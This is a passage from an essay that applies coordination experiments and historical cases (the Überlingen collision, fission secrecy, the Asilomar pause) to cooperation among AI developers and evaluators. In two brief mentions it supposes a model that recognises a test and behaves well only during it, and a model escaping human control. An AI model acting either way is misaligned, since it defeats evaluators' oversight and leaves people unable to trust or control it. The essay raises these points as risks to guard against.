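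These results support starting a safety agreement with two or three members and publishing how well they keep it, so that later members know what to expect. Evaluators who share test methods could do this more easily than developers who compete. In Weber's experiment, the people waiting to join could not hurt those already playing, but a developer outside an agreement can take customers from its members or cause an accident that harms them. So a small agreement may not last long enough to grow unless it benefits its first members.

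Weber's method also doesn't help a group that is already large and stuck. Players in such a group need some way to respond to a careless member other than becoming careless themselves.

### Choosing partners and excluding them

*Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* (Riedl, Rohde and Strobel, 2011) tested the effect of letting players choose whom to play with. Subjects played 30 rounds in groups of 8 or 24. In some groups, everyone had to play with everyone else, as in the original game. In the others, two people interacted only if both agreed.

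Each player's pay was based on the lowest choice among that player and their partners, then multiplied by the share of the group with whom the player interacted, which penalized having fewer partners. Suppose seven players in a group of eight choose 7 and the last chooses 1. A player who chose 7 earns 10 points by keeping all seven partners and 111 by dropping the one who chose 1. But dropping partners for small lapses can lower a player's pay. If two partners choose 6 and everyone else chooses 7, a player who chose 7 earns 110 points by keeping everyone and only 93 by dropping both.

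The freedom to choose partners transformed the results:

| Group | Average effort | Average lowest effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 people, fixed partners | 4.00 | 2.93 |
| 8 people, chosen partners | 6.85 | 6.27 |
| 24 people, fixed partners | 1.78 | 1.00 |
| 24 people, chosen partners | 6.83 | 5.41 |

In nine of the ten smaller groups whose members could choose their partners, everyone was choosing 7 within ten rounds. The larger groups did nearly as well, although Riedl and colleagues ran only three of each kind.

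Exclusion was the main reason players chose high effort. In the smaller groups, players excluded their lowest-choosing partner in the next round 38.5% of the time if that partner had chosen less than they had. They excluded partners who had chosen at least as much as they had only 0.6% of the time. Most of the excluded low choosers raised their effort afterwards, and the other players usually let them back in. In the groups of 24, the share of possible partnerships that formed fell from 88% in the first round to 59% in the third, then rose above 97% by the eleventh. Exclusion was rare by the end, so an outside observer might have wrongly concluded that the threat was unnecessary.

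Players in the smaller groups who dropped a partner reduced their own short-term earnings in slightly more than half of cases. Theory had given little reason to expect success. Letting players choose their partners creates many more equilibria, and the method Riedl and colleagues used to predict which one would last still selected the one where everyone chooses 1.

Safety actors can exclude one another in some ways. For example, evaluators could share their unpublished tests only with groups that keep them secret, and AI companies could share security warnings only with companies that protect them. The comparison with the experiment is limited, though, because players could look up every earlier choice by everybody in the group, while AI companies can hide how much care they take. More importantly, exclusion fully protected the players from a careless partner. If a developer causes a disaster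 that harms everybody, its rivals suffer even if they had cut it off. To prevent this, exclusion would have to change the careless developer's behaviour in time, for example by denying it customers or computer chips.

### Higher rewards, leaders and talk

An employer or a government may be able to change the payoffs directly. *Leadership and Overcoming Coordination Failure with Asymmetric Costs* (Brandts, Cooper and Fatas, 2006) studied groups of four "employees" who were likely to coordinate poorly at first. Each employee chose to work hard for 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours and lost some points for every hour. All four received a bonus for each hour worked by whoever had chosen the fewest. The bonus was 8 points per hour in the first ten rounds and 14 in the next twenty.

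The higher bonus makes it less risky to move up from 0 hours. If each employee loses 7 points per hour worked, someone who moves from 0 hours to 10 loses 70. With the low bonus, they earn 80 if the other three do the same, so they need to be about 96% confident that each of them will. With the high bonus, they earn 140 and need to be only 79% confident. Coordination improved after the bonus increased in every version of the experiment.

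Brandts and colleagues also varied who faced the higher costs. In one version, an hour cost one employee 1 point and the other three 9 points each. The first to raise their effort tended to be people with the most common cost in their group. The researchers had expected the low-cost employee to lead the recovery, since that person risked least. They suggest that the players who shared the most common cost may have identified with one another, or found it easier to act with people in the same position. The differences between the versions largely faded in later rounds.

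In an earlier study by Brandts and Cooper, in which everyone had the same costs, groups usually recovered gradually. Some members raised their effort first, kept it high for a while, and eventually led the others to raise theirs. Several leaders were far more effective than one. This suggests that two or three similar AI developers adopting a precaution together would influence the rest more than a lone developer, or one for which the precaution is unusually cheap. The leaders also need to be able to bear the cost for some time, because the others don't respond at once.

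According to Weber, experimenters found that letting participants talk improved coordination in small groups but that large groups still struggled. In a group of 15, each member has to trust the promises of 14 others.

People can also signal their intentions by paying to take part. In another experiment by van Huyck and colleagues, which Crawford describes, 18 people bid in each round for nine places in the game whose payoffs depended on the median choice. All eight groups bid the price so high that they could recover it only by coordinating at the best level, and they reached that level within three to five rounds. Six groups had played the same game without an auction, and all of them had settled at a worse level. The bidders could infer that anyone willing to pay so much expected the group to reach the best level. A demanding condition of membership, such as giving outside inspectors access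 before joining, might reassure the members of a safety agreement in the same way, though it could also keep out the companies that most need to join.

### A catastrophe with an unknown threshold

Players in the minimum-effort game know exactly what each choice costs them. Climate negotiators do not know how much warming would trigger an abrupt and irreversible change, and nobody knows how much caution would prevent an AI catastrophe. A group of experiments about climate change tests how this uncertainty affects cooperation.

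In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) gave 500 students in groups of ten the chance to avert a loss of €15 each. Each player could contribute up to ten cheap chips, at €0.10 each, and up to ten expensive ones, at €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost the €15. Before contributing, the players proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

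The threshold was 150 chips in one version. In the others it was a random number from a range centred on 150, and the players knew only the range. Ten groups played each version.

| Threshold | Groups certain to avert the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | 18% |

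In the second version, the six groups that did not contribute enough to be certain of averting the loss still had at least a 30% chance of doing so. In the third, every group suffered the loss, although the players were only slightly less sure where the threshold lay. A group could have guaranteed that it would avert the loss by contributing 160 chips. Split equally, that contribution would have left each player with €32, compared with €16 if nobody had contributed.

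Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted a sharp change at about this point. Their reasoning is easiest to see in one player's decision whether to hold back a single expensive chip when the group is otherwise contributing enough to be safe.

1. Holding back the chip saves the player €1 and costs them their €0.05 share of its benefit. They gain €0.95.
2. If the threshold is exactly 150, holding back guarantees the catastrophe, so the player loses €15.
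3. If the threshold lies between 145 and 155, one missing chip raises the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. That is an expected loss of €1.50, so the player should still contribute.
4. If it lies between 140 and 160, one missing chip raises the chance by only 5 points. The expected loss is €0.75, less than the €0.95 gained, so the player holds back.

In the last case, uncertainty turns the coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma, so every player has the same reason to hold back and the group ends up far below the threshold. With these payoffs, the change comes when the range is about 15.8 chips wide. People also used their pledges differently, mostly pledging what they meant to give when the range was narrow but mainly trying to encourage others to give when it was wide.

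The students were less selfish than the theory assumed. They gave something even when the ranges were wide, though many stopped once they had bought the cheap chips.

Uncertainty had this effect only because each player considered just their own tenth of the group's loss. When the range was 140 to 160, withholding a chip cost the group an expected €8 and saved the player €1. A player who cared equally about all ten members would have contributed the chip, and would also have done so when the range was 100 to 200. Safety actors who count everyone's losses should therefore be much less sensitive to an unknown threshold than companies or governments that count mainly their own.

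The size of the loss also matters. If the catastrophe had cost each player €150, even a self-interested player would have had reason to contribute across the widest range. A developer that expected an AI disaster to ruin it might therefore hold back despite great uncertainty. But restraint would cost it much more than a few euros, and nobody knows how much one developer's restraint would reduce the risk.

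In Barrett and Dannenberg's earlier experiments, uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be did not affect cooperation. AI campaigners who work to show that the worst outcome would be even worse than people think may therefore do little to increase cooperation, because it is weakened by uncertainty about which step would bring that outcome about.

Most research on dangerous AI abilities will leave a wide range of possible thresholds. In the experiment, no group reached safety when the range was narrowed from 100 chips to 20, because even the narrower range was too wide. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether better information could rescue a group that had started out uncertain. They put players in groups of six and gave each player $40 and ten rounds in which to contribute.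 If a group's total fell short of the threshold, its players lost 90% of their remaining money. At first, the players knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some groups unexpectedly learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132.

The wider warning did not produce the needed cooperation. The narrower one increased cooperation and made catastrophe less likely, but not reliably. When information arrives late, players are already used to contributing little and have fewer rounds left to catch up. In AI, a clear warning might come from an accident, or from a test that shows a model escaping human control. Developers would do well to agree beforehand how to respond, since they might have little time to build trust afterwards.

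Uncertainty about AI is deeper than in either experiment, because nobody can give reliable odds for where a threshold lies. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports that every group succeeded when it knew the threshold, and that groups did worst when they knew neither the threshold nor the odds. Groups coped better with uncertainty when members signalled early that they were willing to contribute and to share the burden fairly. Hurlstone and colleagues also describe an experiment with a known threshold, in which three richer players contributed nothing for three rounds while three poorer players gave the maximum. Groups often kept to this unequal pattern until they could announce what they planned to give. The richer players then promised to make up the difference, and many more groups avoided the catastrophe.

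When the threshold is too uncertain to deter anyone, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend enforcement, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. For AI, governments could set a definite limit and penalise anyone who crosses it. The limit might be wrong, because it would still be uncertain where the danger begins. But each developer would know the penalty for crossing it, so deterrence would no longer depend on persuading developers that their own next step would trigger disaster.

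Some people doubt that AI poses a catastrophic threat. Every player in these experiments knew that the threshold existed, so the results don't show how to persuade such people. Hurlstone and colleagues note that groups facing an uncertain threshold still cooperate more than groups with no threshold. Agreement that a dangerous point exists may therefore help even if its location stays unknown.

### Acting as if one's own vote decides

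To respond rationally to the unilateralist's curse, people have to ask what the others must believe in the cases where their own choice matters. Juries that can convict only by a unanimous vote are a convenient way to test whether people do this. Suppose each juror has a private clue that is right 70% of the time, and guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand. In equilibrium, jurors whose clues point to innocence still vote to convict about 65% of the time in a jury of six and about 31% in a jury of three.

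Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey ran this kind of test with groups of three and six in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). Under the unanimity rule, a large fraction of people voted to convict even when their own clues pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. But the groups convicted the innocent less often under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The theory described individual votes better than group verdicts, partly because a few people who depart from it can change a verdict that must be unanimous.

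These players at least partly considered what the others' votes would mean. That is more encouraging than the experiments of Lewis and colleagues, where people barely became more cautious as the number of others who could act grew. But the jury experiment was unusually clear, because players knew how reliable every clue was and exactly when their own vote would count. A researcher deciding whether to publish a dangerous finding may not even know how many others have made it, so relying on that researcher to work out the right degree of caution alone would be unwise.

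### From students to organisations

Most players in these experiments were students playing for small sums. Higher stakes would probably make people think harder, but would not by themselves make coordination easier. If Van Huyck and colleagues had multiplied every payoff by a million, a player choosing between 7 and 1 would still have needed 50% confidence that everyone else would choose 7. Fear of a large loss might even have led more people to choose the safe option, 1.

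Organisations may coordinate better than individuals do. Riedl and colleagues mention an experiment in which each of the five players was a group of people, and these groups reached better outcomes than individual players did. They also cite work in which Danish participants coordinated unusually well in groups of up to six. Among the people researchers have tested, larger groups usually fail to coordinate, but the size at which a group fails probably depends on who its members are.

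The ban on talking in the basic game makes real coordination look harder than it is, because safety actors can hold meetings, sign contracts and appoint a leader. Other features make it look easier, because players learn the result of every round within minutes and can try again. A developer may release only a few major models a year and may not find out for a long time how careful its rivals were. Many groups settled on a good outcome only after several rounds of bad results, and safety actors will not get those rounds if the first bad result is a catastrophe.

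The biggest difference is that players in the experiments agree on the payoffs. This makes their failures more instructive, because they show that people can fail to coordinate even when nobody disputes which outcome is best. But it makes their successes harder to apply to AI safety, where people often dispute which choice is the careful one. In Riedl and colleagues' game, everyone could see that 7 was the careful choice and that a player who chose 1 had let the others down. In AI safety, someone who supports a law that another group considers harmful may seem careless to that group, and may think the same of them. If each side then excluded the other, they would lose the benefits of working together, and neither would become more careful.

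## Case histories from other dangerous fields

On the night of 1 July 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo jet collided near the German town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board. Both crews and the air traffic controller wanted to avoid a collision, and each aircraft carried working equipment designed to prevent one. The case is unusually similar to the coordination problems studied in laboratory experiments, except that the people involved had less than a minute to act and could not try again. Most other disasters and failed campaigns mix coordination problems with rivalry or honest disagreement.

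### Two instructions over Lake Constance

The passenger jet, a Tupolev, was flying from Moscow to Barcelona, and the cargo jet, a Boeing, from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet, on paths that crossed at right angles. Each had a collision warning system called TCAS. When two aircraft with TCAS come too close, their systems exchange signals, so that one crew gets an order to climb and the other an order to descend.

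| | Tupolev climbs | Tupolev descends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Boeing climbs** | Danger | Safe |
| **Boeing descends** | Safe | Danger |

The crews had no reason to prefer one safe combination to the other and only needed to follow the same plan, but there were two plans that night. This timeline comes from the official *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), published by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

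| Seconds before the collision | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend, but both descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev crew |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reports its descent, but the controller does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |

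A copilot in the Tupolev's cockpit, who had no official duties on that flight, pointed out that TCAS was ordering a climb. The pilot in command replied, "He is guiding us down," meaning the controller. The controller did not know about the TCAS orders because the equipment did not yet transmit them to the ground. The Tupolev crew had only seconds to work out that an order to climb probably meant an order to descend for the other aircraft, and they had never been able to practise with TCAS in a simulator.

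The written rules were unclear about whether pilots should obey TCAS or the controller. The Tupolev's flight manual described keeping a lookout and obeying the controller as the most important protections against a collision, and TCAS as an additional aid. Yet the airline's rules prohibited manoeuvres contrary to a TCAS order. According to the manufacturer's guide, TCAS was a backup to air traffic control, but pilots were to follow it when the two conflicted. The BFU listed these incomplete and partly contradictory regulations among the causes of the accident.

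Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, simulated the encounter and found that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had obeyed TCAS. The controller's instruction might also have prevented the collision by itself, though it came too late to ensure the required separation. The Tupolev descended 1,110 feet before the collision, so it would have passed about that far below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. Like the different conventions the two driving models had learned, the two rules could each work alone but not together.

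In October 2002 the investigators recommended that pilots obey TCAS whatever the controller says, unless doing so would be too dangerous. The International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets worldwide standards, gave TCAS precedence in November 2003, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, an aviation company's account of the accident. Pilots trained in the United States had already been following TCAS over controllers, according to the aviation site Code7700. Either order of precedence would have removed the contradiction, but TCAS coordinates both aircraft at once, while a controller instructs one crew at a time and may not know what the other crew is doing.

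Another rule may have done harm by keeping other controllers from stepping in. Controllers in the German city of Karlsruhe saw the danger more than two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to phone the responsible controller in Zurich, whose main phone lines were down for maintenance. They could have broadcast a warning on the emergency radio frequency, but the regulations required them to coordinate with Zurich first. Such a rule normally prevents contradictory instructions, but it needs an exception for when nobody can reach the person in charge. AI regulators with overlapping powers would need to agree, before an emergency, whose order a developer should follow and who may act if that regulator does not respond.

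### More guards, less security

TCAS was an extra layer of protection, as are additional guards at a nuclear facility. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could produce less security, although people often assume that extra layers can only help. He was challenging experts who had urged the US Congress to post more guards at nuclear facilities after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* lists Sagan's three reasons as common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

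A common-mode error is a single failure that defeats several safeguards at once. For example, a guard who secretly works for thieves could let them past all the others. Suppose each honest guard has an independent 80% chance of stopping an intruder, each guard has a 1% chance of being a traitor, and one traitor is enough to defeat the whole force.

| Number of guards | Chance of stopping the intruder |
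| --- | --- |
| 1 | 79% |
| 2 | 94% |
| 3 | 96% |
| 5 | 95% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 82% |

The third guard helps a little, but every guard after that makes the site less secure. The best number depends on the assumptions, and a site that expects a large armed attack would need more than three guards. AI evaluators can have a similar problem. If ten of them run the same test, a model that recognises the test and behaves well during it will fool all ten.

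Social shirking is a volunteer's dilemma. A guard who hears an alarm may leave it to a colleague, especially when there are many. With overcompensation, the managers of a heavily guarded site might keep more dangerous material there or relax other precautions. This resembles the risk compensation of AI developers who respond to better safety methods by building more powerful systems.

Everyone at the site except any traitors wants the material to be safe, though guards also want to avoid effort. Managers know how many guards they have but may not know how independent they are. Managers could vet guards more thoroughly, assign each alarm to a named guard, and keep other precautions in place when they hire more people.

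Sagan's work explains how extra guards could backfire, but it is weak evidence of how often they do. Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simplified security system in which managers added guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-mode error. But a simulation of a generic site cannot show whether any particular nuclear facility has too many guards.

### Washington's rival carbon plans

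In 2016, Washington State voted on Initiative 732, which would have created the first state carbon tax in the US. Its sponsor, Carbon Washington, gathered more than 350,000 signatures to put the initiative on the ballot. A tax of $25 per ton of carbon pollution from fossil fuels would have paid for a lower sales tax, rebates of up to $1,500 a year for 460,000 low-income households, and a tax cut for manufacturers (Carbon Washington, 2016). Opponents included major environmental groups that only a year earlier had supported the governor's proposal to cap emissions and charge polluters (Fortune, 2016).

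A coalition called the Alliance for Jobs and Clean Energy wanted to spend the money instead of returning it through tax cuts. According to republicEn, a conservative climate group, the coalition supported a plan that would send 75% of the revenue to clean energy and 25% to disadvantaged communities. Alliance members argued that Initiative 732 did too little to protect poor households. The Sierra Club, a large environmental organisation, also objected that it put no cap on emissions.

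The two sides knew about each other's plans long before the vote. In November 2015, Friedman backed the alliance on behalf of the group Conservation Northwest in *Support the Alliance for Jobs and Clean Energy’s carbon initiative*, and acknowledged that people might be confused about which campaign to support. Both campaigns then planned to put measures on the 2016 ballot. The alliance later withdrew its plan because Initiative 732 was already on the ballot, according to Planetizen's *Why Don't Environmentalists Support Washington's Carbon Tax Measure?*. But it didn't support Initiative 732 either, so voters could choose only between a carbon tax that many environmentalists disliked and no carbon tax.

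The dispute began much like Bach or Stravinsky, in which each side prefers its own plan but would accept the other's over nothing. By election day, some opponents evidently preferred passing nothing, at least for the time being, to passing Initiative 732. This could be reasonable if they expected to pass a better law later. With the payoffs used earlier for two rival AI bills, 10 for a group's own bill and 6 for the other, a group should hold out only if its own bill has more than a 60% chance of passing later. The threshold would be higher if the calculation included the harm from delay.

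The Carbon Tax Center's *The 2016 Washington state carbon tax referendum* reports that voters rejected the initiative by 1,571,080 votes to 1,091,626 in the count of 13 November. To reverse the result, supporters would have needed to win over about 15% of those who voted no. Environmental groups might have managed that if they had united behind the initiative, but national fossil-fuel interests had also given money to the campaign against it, as Harvey reported in *The bizarre fight over Washington’s measure to tax carbon*.

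In 2018 the alliance's coalition put its own carbon fee on the ballot as Initiative 1631, which also failed. It won about 43% of the vote, compared with 41% for Initiative 732, so the alliance's way of spending the money was not enough to win a majority. The comparison is rough, since the two elections had different voters and campaigns, but it suggests that division among environmentalists was at most part of the reason for the first defeat.

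The sponsors probably had their best chance to cooperate before anybody collected signatures, when they could still change the text. One group complained that the sponsors had not adequately included the communities most affected, Eos reported. But Initiative 732 had the support of some Republican lawmakers, who might have opposed a joint draft that raised money for new spending. Campaigners for AI laws also have to decide whether to seek new allies at the risk of losing existing ones.

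### A false vaccination campaign

In July 2011, people in Pakistan learned that the CIA had used a vaccination campaign as cover in its hunt for Osama bin Laden. The Taliban used the news in propaganda against vaccines and the people who gave them. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) estimated that vaccination rates fell by 23% to 39%.

The researchers compared children born at different times in different districts. The rumours should have had the most influence where Islamist parties had strong support, so they checked whether vaccination fell more in those districts. Suppose the vaccination rate fell from 60% to 40% in districts with strong Islamist support and from 60% to 55% in the others. The method would attribute a fall of 15 percentage points to the events of 2011, assuming that both kinds of district would otherwise have changed by the same amount. It would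 miss any harm that the news did equally everywhere.

The decline was larger for girls than for boys, according to SciTechDaily. In an earlier working paper, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann used a different measure from the published version and reported a fall of 12% to 20% for each standard deviation of support for Islamist parties. Neither measure separates the effect of the ruse from that of the Taliban's campaign. In an article summarising their results, the researchers explain that the news made existing rumours more credible.

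This was mainly a conflict of aims. The CIA wanted to find bin Laden, health workers wanted to protect children, and the Taliban wanted to discredit the health workers. The CIA gained from the cover, while Pakistani families suffered much of the harm. Parents who can't tell real vaccination campaigns from fake ones have reason to distrust them all, so a single deception can destroy trust that thousands of honest workers have built.

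The ruse depended on secrecy, so health organisations had no chance to object, and better communication between the agencies was not a realistic remedy. A standing ban on using health programmes as cover would not have required anyone to reveal the operation. Governments that want foreign developers to accept AI safety inspections might need a similar ban on using inspectors as spies, with penalties strong enough to make it credible.

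### Keeping fission secret

In January 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in New York, learned that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. If each split released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split other atoms in a chain reaction, and a bomb might be possible. Szilard wanted physicists to keep such results from Nazi Germany. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs what happened from letters and interviews.

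Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, dismissed the idea with "Nuts!" According to Szilard's recollections in *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi thought a chain reaction was only a "remote possibility", which he put at 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if they might die of it. Szilard recalled that both he and Fermi wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the danger, while Szilard thought it meant preparing for it.

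On 2 February, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was likely to try the same experiments. He said that physicists in New York were discussing whether to withhold publications, and promised to send a cable if they decided anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, but did not mention secrecy. When no cable came, the French team assumed that the Americans had dropped the idea. In March the team published its discovery that uranium releases neutrons when it splits.

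Szilard and Fermi had just found the same thing. Fermi opposed secrecy, but when he discussed it with Szilard and the physicist Edward Teller, he agreed to follow the majority, and the Columbia group asked its journal to delay publication. Once the French paper appeared, Fermi thought there was nothing left to keep secret. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published how many neutrons each split released, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible.

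Szilard's group then proposed a formal plan. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised their support, a team in Washington agreed to hold back future papers, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

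Joliot's team cabled on 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already reported similar work in Washington. Szilard replied that the Washington team had found a different, harmless kind of neutron emission and had since promised to cooperate. Joliot decided to publish anyway, and on 22 April his team's estimate of three to four neutrons per split appeared in print. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

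The French situation had been partly a stag hunt. If they held back and others published, they would lose credit and perhaps funding, and as far as they knew, the plan came from two refugees at the edge of the Columbia group. They also thought that laboratories everywhere were working on the question, though according to Weart only Columbia was doing a similar experiment. This mistake could have made holding back look much riskier. In the stag hunt between AI developers described earlier, a player needs 60% confidence in a single partner, but about 88% in each of four. Later in April, Joliot wrote to Szilard that he accepted the principle of an agreement, but that it would have to include every laboratory likely to study the question.

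The physicists also disagreed about facts. Joliot's team, Fermi and Bohr all doubted that anyone could build a bomb soon, and thought that secret papers would probably reach Germany anyway. Better assurances would not have answered those doubts.

Weart suggests that the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. A prompt cable from Szilard might also have stopped the first French paper. Secrecy caused misunderstandings within Columbia too. George Pegram, the head of its physics department, decided to publish partly because Rabi had found that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, already knew the results. Rabi thought the secret was out, but Goldhaber had heard it from Szilard and promised to keep it.

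Withholding results worked better in 1940. That spring, Fermi and a colleague found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a nuclear reactor. Fermi was furious when Szilard asked him to keep the finding secret, but agreed when Pegram later asked too. German physicists later measured carbon's absorption incorrectly, abandoned carbon, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they never obtained in sufficient quantity.

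Individual restraint still had gaps. In June 1940, two physicists in Berkeley published a crucial step towards making plutonium because they hadn't realised that their work had anything to do with fission. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had already begun asking journal editors to send papers on uranium to a committee before printing them. The committee could recognise dangers that authors had missed, and it planned to have the papers published eventually with their original dates so that authors would get credit. By then Germany was defeating France, and physicists who had opposed censorship a few months earlier now accepted it. Smyth's official US history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, describes Breit's arrangement as purely voluntary and very successful.

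### The pause on recombinant DNA research

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared that they might create dangerous microbes. In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg met a small group of leading scientists, who decided to ask all researchers to pause certain experiments. According to Time's *Doomsday*, these experiments either involved animal tumour viruses or would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

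In a letter published in *Science* and *Nature*, the group asked for a pause until an international conference could assess the hazards. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the US National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The conference met at Asilomar in California from 24 to 27 February 1975, seven months after the letter appeared in *Science*.

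The table compares the pause with the two attempts to keep fission research secret.

| | Fission, 1939 | Fission, 1940 | Recombinant DNA, 1974 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who asked | Szilard and a few colleagues | Breit's committee | Leading biologists in the field |
| How they asked | Private letters and cables | Letters to journal editors | An open letter in two journals |
| What they wanted to hold back | Results related to chain reactions | Papers the committee judged sensitive | Specific kinds of experiment |
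| When it would end | When publication was certain to be harmless | No fixed date | After an international conference |
| Result | Failed within weeks | Held through the war | Held until the conference |

The field's small size probably helped in 1974, since the methods were new and the specialists knew one another's work. But size can't be the whole explanation, because only two groups had done the crucial fission experiment in early 1939 and they still failed to agree.

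Shared norms seem to have mattered more. Szilard asked physicists to give up open publication, which many of them regarded as part of scientific morality. Berg's group asked biologists only to postpone some experiments, and they could still publish and debate everything else. The group's members were also prominent researchers in the field who would have to stop their own experiments. Because the request was public, each laboratory knew that the others had seen it.

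Because the pause had a clear end, biologists gave up less by joining it. A biologist who waited for the conference could expect rivals to wait about as long, whereas Szilard's plan could have lasted indefinitely. Breit's committee shows that an end date isn't always necessary, at least when a war has persuaded people of the danger and editors can hold back any paper that breaks the agreement. Three cases are too few to show how much each feature contributed.

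The biologists also had less to lose commercially than AI developers do. According to the *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975), the new techniques had no practical application yet. Commercial interest was growing, and Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic methods during the pause, but no company stood to lose customers by waiting. A pause that cost AI developers revenue every month would be harder to sustain, even with the same clear scope and end date.

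The pause succeeded as an act of coordination, but no one knows whether it prevented any accidents. The claim that everyone observed it is also hard to check, because a laboratory that carried on would have had good reason to hide it.

### Judging the cases as evidence

Researchers usually pick cases that went badly wrong, which makes it hard to tell which features caused the failure. The air traffic company in Zurich had let one controller work alone on quiet nights for years, and nearly all of those nights ended safely. If environmental groups were divided over 80% of the climate measures that failed, that would be evidence that division contributes to failure only if they were divided over a smaller share of the measures that passed.

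Investigators can learn from near misses because they share many features with disasters. According to MiGFlug, Japanese investigators examined a 2001 near-collision between two airliners and also asked ICAO to give TCAS precedence over controllers, but their report came out eleven days after the Überlingen collision. Investigators who study near misses promptly could give AI developers and regulators a similar warning without waiting for a catastrophe.

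In some cases, we can better estimate what would have happened if people had chosen differently. Eurocontrol could rerun the Überlingen encounter with recorded flight data, and the vaccination study could compare districts. There is no similar evidence for Szilard's 1939 plan. Weart writes that it came "within an inch of success", but German and Soviet scientists already knew about fission and might have measured the neutrons themselves. It is also unclear whether success would have helped, because the French paper prompted research in Britain as well as in Germany, so the plan might have delayed the Allies too.

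Historical records also differ on why Joliot refused. Smyth attributes the refusal to a letter in an American journal. Joliot's letter to Szilard gives only two reasons, that other laboratories were working on the problem and that the press had already explained the work's importance. His colleagues later recalled that they had also worried about losing credit and funding. If those worries were decisive, the physicists needed a stronger guarantee of credit, but if Joliot's letter was candid, they mainly needed more laboratories to join earlier.

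The six cases illustrate different problems. Only the collision was almost purely a coordination failure, and a clear rule of precedence was the right remedy. The fission and carbon-tax cases combined coordination problems with disagreement and competing interests, and it is unclear whether better coordination alone would have changed either result. The vaccination ruse was mostly a conflict, and Sagan's guards are a warning about a mechanism rather than a historical event. The recombinant DNA pause shows that scientists can coordinate well, but in most of the other five cases talking might have changed little, so those five are weak evidence that AI safety actors need to talk to one another more.

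## The record of AI developers

Several of the companies that build the most advanced AI began as attempts to make AI safer. They have customers, investors and rivals, unlike the biologists who paused their experiments in 1974. Their record shows how far developers concerned about safety have held back when doing so costs them money.

### Companies founded on safety

In May 2015, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good for somebody other than Google to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, the year before. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In December 2015, Altman, Musk and a group of researchers announced OpenAI as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges. By 2019, OpenAI wanted far more computing power than donations would buy, so it set up a for-profit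 arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft.

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls asking himself whether to work on AI at all. He decided that the danger of AI depended heavily on how people built it, and that a careful company could lower the risk from its competitors' models as well as its own.

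Both sets of founders assumed that powerful AI was coming anyway and that the world would be safer if they were among those building it. Critics reply that each such company adds a competitor to the race it was meant to make safer, and gives the next group of worried researchers a reason to start a company of their own.

The best evidence for the charge is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Google already had a chatbot but had not released it to the public. Within about ten weeks it announced a competitor to ChatGPT, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge he wanted people to know that "we made them dance". According to Anthropic's 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety*, the company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. This restraint did not slow the field for long, because OpenAI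 released ChatGPT a few months later and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

Anthropic has since moved from holding back to leading. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) describes it as the company currently winning the race, and Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

How much the safety-minded companies accelerated AI is harder to establish. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and large technology companies had strong commercial reasons to build on it. Without OpenAI, the public race might have begun a year or two later, or with a different company's chatbot. I know of no way to tell with confidence which would have happened, and the critics and the founders both tend to assume the one that supports their case.

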